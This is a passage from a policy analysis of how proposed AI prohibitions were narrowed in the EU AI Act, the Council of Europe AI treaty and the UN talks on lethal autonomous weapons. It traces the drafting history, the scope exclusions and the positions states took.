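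The case for imposing duties instead of a ban seems strongest for face searches in recordings. Where police already run these searches, requiring permission and annual reports is an improvement, and few governments would have accepted a complete ban. The case is weakest for emotion recognition by police. If the technology is too unreliable to use on employees, keeping its logs for six months does little to help a suspect whose face it has misread.

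### The five survival measures

The table compares what the Act still prohibits with what Parliament voted for.

| Practice | Conduct | Actors | Exceptions | Verb | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work and in education; police and borders removed | Employers, schools and suppliers; Parliament also bound police and border authorities | Medical and safety reasons; Parliament had none | "shall be prohibited" | Binding since February 2025 |
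| Predictive policing | Predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality; Parliament had no "solely" | Everyone the Act covers | Support for a human assessment already based on facts; Parliament had none | "shall be prohibited" | Binding since February 2025 |
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring listed traits about individuals; Parliament covered all sensitive or protected traits | Everyone the Act covers, with unclear room for police | Labelling and filtering lawful datasets, and some police work; Parliament excepted only therapy with consent | "shall be prohibited" | Binding since February 2025 |
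| Face searches in recordings | Untargeted searches only; Parliament banned all but approved searches for serious crimes | Police; Parliament bound everyone | None for untargeted searches; targeted ones are lawful under conditions | "In no case shall" | A duty for high-risk systems, applying from December 2027 |
| Untargeted scraping | Building or expanding face databases, as Parliament proposed | Everyone the Act covers | None | "shall be prohibited" | Binding since February 2025 |

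## Scope: national security and private companies

The AI Act's negotiators loosened most of its bans by editing the bans themselves. A scope exclusion, such as "This law does not apply to national security", can loosen a ban without changing its wording. Anyone who reads only the article with the ban will think it still binds the intelligence services.

A scope exclusion of this kind goes further than an exception. Police who rely on the exceptions to the EU's ban on live facial recognition need permission from a court or an independent authority. An excluded body doesn't need that permission, because the law that requires it doesn't apply to that body. Nor is the body subject to the law's record-keeping rules, its complaints procedure or the regulator who might have asked whether the work really concerned national security.

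### From a list of bans to a duty to think about bans

The Framework Convention on AI shows how much this can weaken a ban, though its drafters also deleted the bans from the text. States negotiated the treaty at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and from the Council of the EU, which represents governments in EU lawmaking.

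In *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2021), a Council of Europe preparatory committee set out what the treaty might contain. It used the term "red lines" and recommended that states be able to impose a moratorium or ban on AI uses that pose an unacceptable risk. The two candidates it mentioned were using biometrics to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions, especially if this leads to mass surveillance, and social scoring that decides who gets essential services. But it wrote only that these "may require particular attention", allowed for legitimate exceptions, and advised states to consider a ban only if no other feasible measure would work as well.

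Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the negotiations, went much further in his first draft. Article 14 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) listed practices that "shall be banned":

- the use of biometrics by public authorities to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions
- social scoring that decides access to essential services, if it leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context
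- any other use by public authorities that is incompatible with democratic values, has no legitimate aim and is not necessary in a democratic society

The biometrics ban had no exceptions. Read literally, it would probably have covered face-matching gates at airports as well as cameras pointed at a demonstration, so it needed some narrowing. The scoring ban had much the same conditions as the one in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but it also covered companies. The last item was really a standard, because someone would have to decide what democratic values require.

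The list was soon dropped. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, named no forbidden practice and required states only to "provide for the possibility" of a moratorium or ban where a national authority found one appropriate and necessary.

The wording became a little firmer in July, when the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required states to "put in place mechanisms" for a moratorium, a ban "or other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's December draft (2023) had the whole article in square brackets, which negotiators use for text they haven't agreed on.

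By March 2024 the mechanisms had also been removed. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) required each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This duty is in Article 16(4) of the treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted on 17 May and opened for signature in September.

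The duty is binding but requires very little. A government that considers no use of AI incompatible with human rights has nothing to assess. If it does find such a use, it can assess the need for a ban, decide against one and still comply with this article. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), which isn't an authoritative interpretation, confirms that each state makes both judgements for itself. Campaigners can at least ask a government what it has assessed and why it decided against a ban.

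It isn't clear who wanted the list removed. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), Schneider said that the revised draft reflected comments from all delegations, including observers. The EU had a motive, because a flat ban in the treaty would have contradicted the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which let police use live facial recognition for three purposes. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations, notes that the EU needed to avoid a conflict between the treaty and the Act. But no published amendment links the deletion to the EU or anyone else.

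### How Article 3 divides companies, security and defence

The first two drafts applied to both public and private actors. They excluded only national defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute puts defence outside the organisation's remit. The preparatory committee had treated that point as settled, but it left national security open because it expected difficulties.

By December 2023 the negotiators had several rival versions of Article 3. One option for companies was to cover everyone equally. Another was to bind public authorities and ask states to take "appropriate steps" about everyone else. The third was to cover everyone but let states deal with companies progressively. The negotiators also had four versions of a clause on national security.

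The adopted article treats each group differently:

| Who or what | What Article 3 requires |
|---|---|
| Public authorities, and companies acting for them | The state must apply the treaty |
| Other companies | The state must "address risks and impacts", and declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" |
| National security | The state need not apply the treaty, "with the understanding that" the activities respect international law and democratic institutions |
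| National defence | Outside the treaty |

States can choose between applying the treaty to companies and taking other measures. The explanatory report says that a state doesn't necessarily need new legislation and may use voluntary measures. So one country could make the treaty's principles binding on a bank, while another could ask the bank to sign a code of conduct.

The final national security clause is looser than most of the four versions under consideration in December. Three of them referred to "essential" national security interests, but the final text dropped that word. One version would have let states restrict the treaty only where their activities were "necessary" to protect such interests, but the final text requires only that the activities be "related to" protecting them. The three versions with the word "essential" also used "if" to make respect for international law a condition,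 which the final text changed to an "understanding".

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) says the treaty has a "blanket exemption" for activities that protect "national interests". This misquotes the treaty, which refers to national *security* interests, a narrower category. A state may also choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services. But the treaty doesn't define national security, so each government will at first decide for itself what counts.

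Other human rights law still applies. According to the explanatory report, security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and, where those rights require it, be necessary and proportionate. Someone tracked by an intelligence service can therefore still rely on the European Convention on Human Rights if the country belongs to it. They lose the AI treaty's additional protections, such as its requirements for documentation and independent oversight.

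### Who wanted a narrower treaty

The news site Euractiv reported in *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (June 2023) that the United States led the effort to exclude companies, and that countries were also discussing a broad exclusion for national security. According to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*, the United States proposed to exempt companies by default and let each country decide whether to include them. The European Commission opposed this.

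The talks stalled over the issue in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. All but the United Kingdom were observers at the Council of Europe and had no vote, so the threat not to sign was their main source of influence.

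American industry took the same side. The *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), published by the software industry association SIIA, urged the US Secretary of State to keep binding standards for private industry out of the treaty, arguing that Washington would otherwise hand its regulatory authority to "an unelected European body". The letter is dated 24 January, during the stalled meeting. Euractiv had reported the American position more than seven months earlier, so the letter may have hardened that position but can't have caused it.

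Campaigners fought both exclusions. In July 2023, *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*, a joint statement published by ECNL, opposed blanket exemptions for defence and national security. *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve-outs*, a joint statement published by ARTICLE 19, also called for the treaty to cover the public and private sectors equally. In a unanimous opinion, the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it.

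The final text is a compromise. Every state must do something about companies and declare what it will do, but it can choose voluntary measures, which puts the text closer to the American position than to the Commission's. American pressure may not be the whole explanation. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's origin in the Council of Europe affected how it covers public authorities and private actors. Human rights treaties usually bind states and reach companies only through the obligations they place on states.

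The argument for giving way was that a treaty covering companies would have lost important signatories. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* noted during the last round that the treaty would have less power and reach without the United States, Canada and Japan. Many large AI companies are American, so a treaty without the United States would have missed the government best placed to regulate them. But a treaty that lets the United States rely on voluntary measures may not change those companies much either.

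### The closed drafting group

In September 2022 the negotiating committee set up a drafting group open only to potential parties to the treaty, meaning states and the EU. Civil society and industry observers could attend the full committee but not this group.

Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, wrote to Schneider in protest. At the January 2023 meeting they asked to join the group or at least to listen, and four member states supported closer observation. Schneider answered that observers had been heavily involved in the preparatory work and could still propose text. He said the full committee would meet before and after each drafting session, and everyone would receive the new wording with reasons for the changes. The committee upheld its decision.

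The official record doesn't show who proposed the closed group. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* quotes a Euractiv report that the United States had asked for it "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that there had been no formal decision in September and that the secretariat, under American pressure, wrote the minutes as if there had been one. The meeting report does record a decision. The committee reconsidered the matter in January and kept the group closed.

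Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) criticised the move as a break with the organisation's commitment to openness. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* noted that some of the excluded groups were vocal opponents of facial recognition.

The list of bans was already missing from the draft of 6 January 2023, and at the meeting that followed, the closed drafting group was only starting on the treaty's final clauses, so the dates don't support blaming the group for the loss of the bans. The closed sessions could have affected later changes, including the weaker Article 16 and the exclusions in Article 3. Observers saw the rival versions in December 2023, but the published draft doesn't show which government wanted which version. A government could therefore argue for a wide security exclusion without defending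 it in public at home.

Closing the group also probably hurt campaigners more than companies, though the same rule applied to both. A digital rights group that opposes its own government's position has fewer ways to influence the talks than a software association, which can write to the Secretary of State and expect a hearing.

### Did the concession buy participation?

The concession on scope brought in signatories. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 19 states and the EU as signatories in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. All five countries that had threatened to stay out have signed: the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan in February 2025.

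The concession has not led to ratifications, which make a treaty binding on a country. The database lists only one, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU doesn't count towards those three. On that record, the treaty isn't in force, and none of the five countries that won the concession has accepted any of the treaty's obligations on companies. GPPi's study concludes that the treaty's value will depend on whether countries outside Europe ratify it.

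Weakening the treaty seems to have achieved little so far. The countries that wanted a weaker text haven't ratified it, and the EU, the only party that has, was willing to accept a stronger one. In its declaration, the EU promised to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act. Norway, which has signed but not ratified the treaty, made the same choice for its companies. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

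The concession still has some points in its favour. Governments often take years to ratify treaties, so the United States or Japan could still join. The concession on companies also makes little difference in a country that wants strict rules, because states can opt in. And a treaty without any of the five might have looked like a European arrangement that other governments could ignore. But the concession didn't save the bans, since the drafters had removed them a year before the January 2024 stalemate.

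### The AI Act's exclusion

The exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act widened during the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only AI systems developed or used "exclusively for military purposes". That November, Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, added national security. The Council's December 2022 position excluded military, defence and national security activities and dropped the word "exclusively". Parliament kept the Commission's version in June 2023.

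The final clause combines the two by excluding systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to a recital in the proposal for the EU to join the Council of Europe treaty, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". A private contractor working for an intelligence service is therefore also outside the Act.

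France appears to have pressed hardest for the security and defence exclusion. Its delegation insisted on keeping it in November 2022, according to documents from closed ambassadors' meetings that Maggiore and colleagues obtained. The Council adopted its position a few weeks later, so most other governments at least accepted the exclusion.

Governments justify the national security exclusion with Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". On this view, the exclusion only restates an existing limit on what EU lawmakers can regulate.

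Critics reply that the treaty limit is narrower than the clause. In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on British and French surveillance laws in cases brought by Privacy International and La Quadrature du Net. It held that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security, at least when it orders telecoms companies to keep or hand over data. National law largely governs what a state's own services do without involving such companies. The words "regardless of the type of entity" blur that distinction by also exempting private companies from the Act.

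The critics seem right that the treaty didn't force the EU to exclude so much. But the clause is harder to challenge as unlawful, because Parliament and the Council can choose to regulate less than the treaties allow. A court is more likely to read the clause narrowly than to strike it down. In the 2020 cases, the judges described national security as protection of the state's essential functions against threats such as terrorism, and distinguished it from ordinary crime, even serious crime, so a government that invoked national security for a burglary investigation would probably lose.

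### One system, two users

In a hypothetical case, the police in an EU capital buy software that can follow a face live across 400 street cameras. They first use it to find a man suspected of kidnapping. Two months later, the domestic intelligence service connects to the same cameras and follows the organisers of a protest movement, which it believes a foreign government is funding.

Under the AI Act, the police need a national law that allows the search, permission from a court or an independent authority, and limits on time and place. The intelligence service needs none of these under the Act if its purpose really is national security. According to a recital, if a system sold for police work is later used for national security, that use falls outside the Act. The company still has to meet the duties for high-risk systems because it sold the software to the police.

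The exclusion depends on the purpose of the search, regardless of who operates the cameras. If police officers run the search for the intelligence service, for a genuine national security purpose, the Act doesn't apply to them. If the service then uses the system to help catch shoplifters, the Act applies. Terrorism is harder to classify because it is both a ground for police to seek permission under the Act and a threat to national security. An agency that can plausibly describe its work either way has a reason to call it national security, since it then doesn't need a judge's approval under the Act.

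Even without Article 2(3), the Act's ban might not have applied to the intelligence service, because the ban covers only law enforcement and some intelligence services have no police powers. Parliament's version would have covered the service more clearly, because it banned live identification by everyone except the military. Article 4(2) would still have given the government an argument against applying the ban.

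If the Council of Europe treaty were in force in this country, the police search would be lawful under it as long as the search respected human rights. The explanatory report keeps ordinary police work in scope unless national security is at stake, so the government would have to manage the risks and give people a way to complain. It would have to consider a ban only if it thought such tracking was incompatible with human rights. The government wouldn't have to apply the treaty to the intelligence service at all. Schneider's first draft would have forbidden both uses, because both agencies are public authorities that use biometrics to identify people, and the only exclusion was for defence.

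The protest organisers could still rely on national law, their constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. But they would first have to find out that the service was following them, and neither the Act nor the treaty would require anyone to tell them.

### The five survival measures

Article 2(3) of the AI Act changes which actors and activities the bans cover, but not their wording, exceptions or verbs. The treaty's drafts changed in all these respects.

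| Measure | Preparatory paper, 2021 | First draft, June 2022 | Revised draft, January 2023 | Adopted treaty, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Uses that pose an unacceptable risk; biometrics and social scoring as candidates | Biometric identification, categorisation and emotion recognition; harmful social scoring; other undemocratic uses | "Certain applications", none named | Uses that a state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
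| Actors | Public and private | Public authorities; for social scoring, everyone | Public and private | Public authorities and their contractors; each state decides how to deal with other companies |
| Exceptions and exclusions | "Possible legitimate exceptions"; defence excluded, national security undecided | No exceptions for biometrics; defence excluded | Defence excluded | Defence excluded; states need not apply the treaty to national security; most research before release excluded |
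| Verb | "should provide for the possibility" of a ban | "shall be banned" | "shall … provide for the possibility" of a ban | "shall assess the need" for a ban |
| Legal status | Advice to governments | Chair's proposal | Chair's proposal | Treaty with one of the five ratifications it needs, as of May 2026 |

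## Drafting by consensus: the proposed ban on autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

For more than a decade, campaigners have wanted a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those tasks. States discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report that mostly restates international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. In November the parties gave the group until 2028 to write an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, although 98 states had supported a binding one.

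### What campaigners and the Red Cross wanted

Human Rights Watch (2016), one of the founders of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, argued for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. It expected these weapons to have serious trouble complying with humanitarian and human rights law, and to create a gap in accountability. It also argued that the prospect of machines making life-and-death decisions causes moral outrage, and that even their military advantages could create unjustifiable risks.

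In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a narrower ban, covering systems whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and systems that target people. Other autonomous weapons would stay lawful, with limits on their targets, area and time of operation.

In a working paper for the expert group's session of August and September 2026, the ICRC (2026) repeated its request for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also asked states to restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A school becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it, and a machine may not detect that they have left.

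In a hypothetical case, an army launches a drone to patrol 30 kilometres of road for four hours. The drone has one mode that attacks tanks, choosing each one itself, and another that attacks people who carry rifles. The campaigners' ban would forbid both modes. The Red Cross proposal would forbid the mode that attacks people, but would not forbid the one that attacks tanks if the officers who launch the drone can predict what it will do to tanks and what else it might hit.

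The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is easier to apply than a ban on full autonomy. Some air defence systems already fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, and drafters would have to decide whether those count as fully autonomous. It is usually clear whether a weapon is meant to attack people, so the Red Cross limit marks a difference in kind, not just degree, as Schelling thought workable limits should. The proposed ban on unpredictable systems is less clear-cut, because no weapon is perfectly predictable and someone has to decide how much uncertainty is too much.

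### From guiding principles to a rolling text

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 mandate. The Group of Governmental Experts agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. They affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states must check whether a new weapon is lawful. None of the principles bans anything. In its 2023 report, the group added that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

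Later that year the parties asked the group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as those that opposed one.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, drafted these elements in a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. The versions listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) include drafts from November 2024 and May 2025. The definition took a lot of work, and the list includes three papers on it, or on the functions it covers, that the chair issued in three days in September 2025.

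Many governments were ready to begin negotiations on the May version. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes a September 2025 statement, read out by Brazil for 42 countries, that called this version a "sufficient basis" for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states supported the elements as a basis for negotiations. But their support could not finalize the text. The next version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any party could therefore reopen any paragraph until the last evening.

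### Old law and new law in the December 2025 text

Four clauses in the December text are outright prohibitions, and they differ a good deal in how much they would add to existing law.

| What the clause forbids | Does existing law already forbid it? | Objection in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with humanitarian law | Yes | United States: say "must not be used if" |
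| Using them if their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited | Disputed | United States: unclear, and no new prohibition |
| Using them to attack civilians | Yes | Russia: say "must not" instead of "it is prohibited" |
| Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring ones that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Not in general | Turkey: delete |

The clauses on unnecessary suffering and on civilians closely follow Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Using a drone to attack civilians is already a war crime. Confirming that autonomy is no excuse has some value, but the clauses would not take any lawful weapon out of service.

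The prohibition on weapons "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law) is also circular. Governments disagree about whether machines can tell a fighter from a farmer or a wounded soldier, and a rule against weapons that can't comply doesn't settle that disagreement.

The clause on effects comes closest to the ICRC's proposal on unpredictable weapons. It forbids use where the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The ICRC thinks existing rules require this, because a commander who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects cannot direct them away from civilians. Even so, the clause would have been useful, because it addresses the feature of autonomous weapons that worries people most, and an officer could apply it before a launch instead of arguing afterwards about whether the attack was indiscriminate. The words "as required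 by IHL" weaken it, because the officer must then consult general international humanitarian law to find out how much anticipation is enough.

Only the clause on manufacture and transfer clearly goes beyond restating humanitarian law. That law mostly governs how armies use weapons, while bans on making or selling them come from treaties on specific types, such as chemical weapons and landmines. The clause included an exception for small stocks that armies keep for training and developing countermeasures.

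The December text has no ban on targeting people. The closest provision recommends that states "restrict their use to military objects", which would exclude people if states followed it. In the last week, the ICRC asked the group to restore language limiting the weapons to military objectives by nature, so that provision had weakened too.

### How a ban on weapons without human control became a need for control

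Stop Killer Robots wants rules that forbid anyone to use a weapon without "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The corresponding sentence in the December text states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law.

Governments can accept that sentence partly because it names no actor and contains no "must", so an army cannot break it. The next paragraph does name an actor, but it says only that states "should ensure" control through measures such as limits on targets, area and time, and a way to switch the weapon off. Control has also become a way to comply with the law rather than a separate requirement. A government that is confident its drone attacks only tanks can argue that it already has all the control the context requires.

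In August the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the new wording, "human" describes only the judgment, so the control could be automatic. For example, software can confine a drone to a set area without anyone exercising control during the attack. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to attach "human" to both words.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains the delegates' arguments in machine-made transcripts, which may have occasional wrong words. Israel supported the change because the old phrase might suggest that someone has to supervise the weapon throughout an operation. Britain argued that people are only one part of how armed forces control their weapons, and that human judgment is the critical part. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the old order but would accept the new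 one, though Canada would do so only if the paragraph kept a sentence on the human role in deciding how much control is necessary.

Ireland proposed requiring people to keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

Singapore was right about air defence, but its example didn't justify a reordering that separated "human" from "control". The ICRC agreed that the law doesn't always demand direct control over the weapon, but argued that people must control the weapon's *effects* in a specific attack. The crew of an air defence battery can do that beforehand by limiting where, when and at what targets it can fire.

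States also disagreed about whether the measures of control were compulsory. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" made essential safeguards optional. The ICRC considered the measures a minimum and pointed out that they left armies wide discretion because they set no maximum area or time. Canada did not think the measures were existing obligations or that all of them had to apply together. The August version also dropped the December reference to limiting the number of engagements, which the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted to restore. That limit would have meant deciding in advance how many tanks the drone over the road could attack.

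The adopted report seems to use the new word order. When the chair presented it a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict". The phrase "applicable in armed conflict" is close to one Britain and the United States had supported. Human Rights Watch, Panama and Bangladesh had wanted a broader reference to international law that would more clearly include human rights.

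### A definition based on what a weapon can do

The group agreed on a definition, which it calls a characterization. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator stepping in.

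Later drafts of the definition required a looser connection between a weapon's components. The chair's wording changed from an "integrated combination" in November 2024 to a "functionally integrated" one in December 2025. The chair said the new wording meant the same, but Aurel Sari doubts this in the EJIL: Talk! analysis. A radar, an analysis program and a missile launcher in different places can operate together even if nobody designed them as a single weapon, and which radar supplies the data may change from one attack to the next. On this reading, the new definition is wider, and states may have to legally review equipment that isn't a weapon.

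In the final week, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected proposals to base it on a system's designed purpose or primary function. A state therefore can't exclude a drone from the definition by declaring that it built the drone to destroy vehicles if the drone can also kill people autonomously.

The definition may also have become narrower. The December text included systems whose targets a human had described in advance. By September it had an added sentence about "a specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a group that the attack's planners had chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. His explanation implies that a weapon sent against such a group is outside the definition. A drone that looks for any tank on the road would be covered, but the same drone sent to attack one column that officers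 have already found probably wouldn't be. This seems reasonable if the officers really have picked the column, but it could become a loophole if the drone loses that column and finds another.

### The last week

The group held the last session of its 2024–2026 mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Most delegations had seen the text months before. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), the rolling text dated from 5 June and the draft report from 7 July. The chair had circulated further suggestions in early August.

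Midweek the chair took the group through the paragraphs it had not yet discussed. Much of the dispute that morning concerned verbs, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia did not dispute the content of the paragraph on civilians, but it disliked the words "it is prohibited" and proposed that civilians "must not be" the object of an attack. The chair, who called verbs "something of a headache", answered that other delegations might have a problem with "must".

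Russia's edit did not change what armies may do to civilians. Its wording was arguably closer to the 1977 protocol, which states that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". But the protocol also uses "it is prohibited" for weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The request makes more sense if a government worries that a list of "prohibited" things will look like the start of a treaty.

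Russia also objected to "must" when the word imposed a duty on governments. It wanted to delete a paragraph saying that states "must ensure" effective internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations, because it saw the requirement as interference in states' domestic affairs. Pakistan answered that the mechanisms were internal and that each state could decide how to set them up.

The United States went through the text almost line by line. On the clause about effects that cannot be anticipated, it refused to support "creating a new prohibition that is already covered by existing prohibitions". But a prohibition that existing law fully covers is not new. The objection is more convincing as a worry about wording, since lawyers could dispute whether a slightly different version of an old rule means the same thing, and the United States called this version unclear.

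Some of the American corrections had merit. The draft stated that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". The delegation pointed out that some rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, do depend on the technology. It also objected that the final paragraph made binding rules sound optional by saying that states "should" take all the elements into account. But it wanted to change "must" to "should" in the paragraph on investigating violations, which would have weakened the text more directly.

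Turkey asked the group to delete the clause on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer. It said the clause created a freestanding obligation with consequences for defence planning and industry, which had no place in a non-binding document. This was a fair description of the clause. The objection also shows the problem with seeking agreement by restating existing law. Once governments accept that the text only restates the law, they can reject a clause simply because it is new.

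The group also argued over whether autonomous weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The chair had brought these terms back, to the relief of Stop Killer Robots. Pakistan gave the clearest defence of them. People can judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful only if they can predict what the weapon will do, and they can rely on that judgment only if the weapon consistently behaves as predicted. After an attack, investigators need to trace and explain what happened to hold anyone accountable. If a drone hits a bus, for example, they have to find out whether an officer chose a bad area, the sensor failed or the software mistook the bus for a tank.

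Russia had told the group earlier that morning that it did not understand what the concepts meant in practice, but offered to help define them. The United Arab Emirates noted that they had no agreed technical or legal definition. Turkey wanted "adequately" restored before "predictable and reliable", because nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a system that learns. The chair mentioned none of the four terms in his later summary of the report. He described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood", which resembles the wording the United States proposed that morning.

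The chair issued a revised draft on Thursday, 3 September. The group held no formal session on Friday morning. That afternoon, the chair put his explanation of the definition on the record, heard a statement from Turkey and then stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its official end. He asked the parties to meet again at 7.30 that evening to finish the report. The United Nations transcript ends there, so the public record doesn't show how the parties settled the remaining points.

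### Turkey's reading of "must"

Turkey had prepared its statement for after the adoption but delivered it before the closed session. Turkey, which is not a party to the 1977 protocol, accepted the report on the understanding that every "must" reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only to the extent of its own. It also refused to treat the wording as evidence of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

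On this reading, "must" means that each state has to meet only the obligations it already had. Turkey had proposed writing a similar disclaimer into the text. The chair had objected that changing the verbs, referring to national statements and adding a clause would all serve the same purpose, and called doing all three "braces and belt". Turkey put most of the disclaimer on the record anyway, and the report's recommendations contain qualifiers that Turkey called essential to its agreement.

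Turkey said in open session that the chair had explained the text as restating existing obligations and creating no new ones, and that delegations hadn't disputed this. One government's statement doesn't change the report for the other 127, but a campaigner who later cites the report as a new commitment will probably hear the chair's explanation quoted in reply.

### What disappeared at the end

Austria's delegate gave the bluntest account of the outcome. A week after the adoption, he complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes "brought to the table by a few delegations at last minute". He did not name the paragraphs or the delegations.

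In the transcripts, the paragraph on legal reviews was number 39 midweek, but by Friday afternoon Turkey was calling it number 37, while the definition was still number 25. Two of the paragraphs in between had therefore been deleted or merged with others. The clauses on effects that cannot be anticipated and on manufacture and transfer were both in that part of the text and had drawn objections, but so had several nearby clauses, so the numbering alone doesn't prove that those two disappeared.

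Turkey also listed paragraph 31, on inherently unlawful weapons, among the paragraphs that use "must". The December version of that prohibition began with "It is prohibited", and the United States had asked for "must not be used if". So the states that disliked "prohibited" probably got at least the verb changed.

The South Korean magazine 한겨레21 likewise reported in *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that wording on human control and protection had been dropped after three years of talks. The public couldn't check this at first. The text was still unpublished when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on 5 September, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

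Austria's complaint about timing is only partly fair. The United States told the group midweek that it had "repeatedly stated" its objections, and Turkey had raised the clause on manufacture before, so the objections should not have surprised other governments. But an objection has more force on the last evening, because the other states must then choose between accepting the deletion and losing three years of work, with no time to offer a narrower version of the paragraph. After the March session, WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, relayed a warning from Belgium against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

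In EU lawmaking, the Council needed Parliament's votes, and Parliament could trade a ban it wanted for something else. Supporters of an autonomous weapons ban had less to trade. They wanted a report more than their opponents did, so a threat to block it would have been hard to believe.

### The case against new prohibitions

At the meeting where Austria complained, Russia said that humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions before problems appear. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war, presumably because machines can be more accurate than frightened soldiers. Russia agrees that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

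The United States also holds that existing law is enough, though its objections in September were more about legal detail. A government that already reviews its weapons and trains its officers can reasonably ask what a new prohibition would add, especially one that its enemies might sign and ignore. A ban written around today's drones could also cover a defensive system that saves civilians.

These are decent arguments against a badly drafted ban, but they don't show that existing law is enough. The governments in the group couldn't agree on whether that law requires people to anticipate a weapon's effects, whether it requires weapons to be predictable, or who is responsible when a machine chooses the target. Turkey called the attribution of individual criminal responsibility in such cases "not fully settled". If Turkey is right, a state can't rely on existing law to deter a commander who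 could launch a drone and blame the software.

Letting each state decide what counts as human control is also hard to distinguish from having no common rule. A government could count the decision to launch a drone as control over everything the drone does for the next four hours.

### Whether the weaker text was worth having

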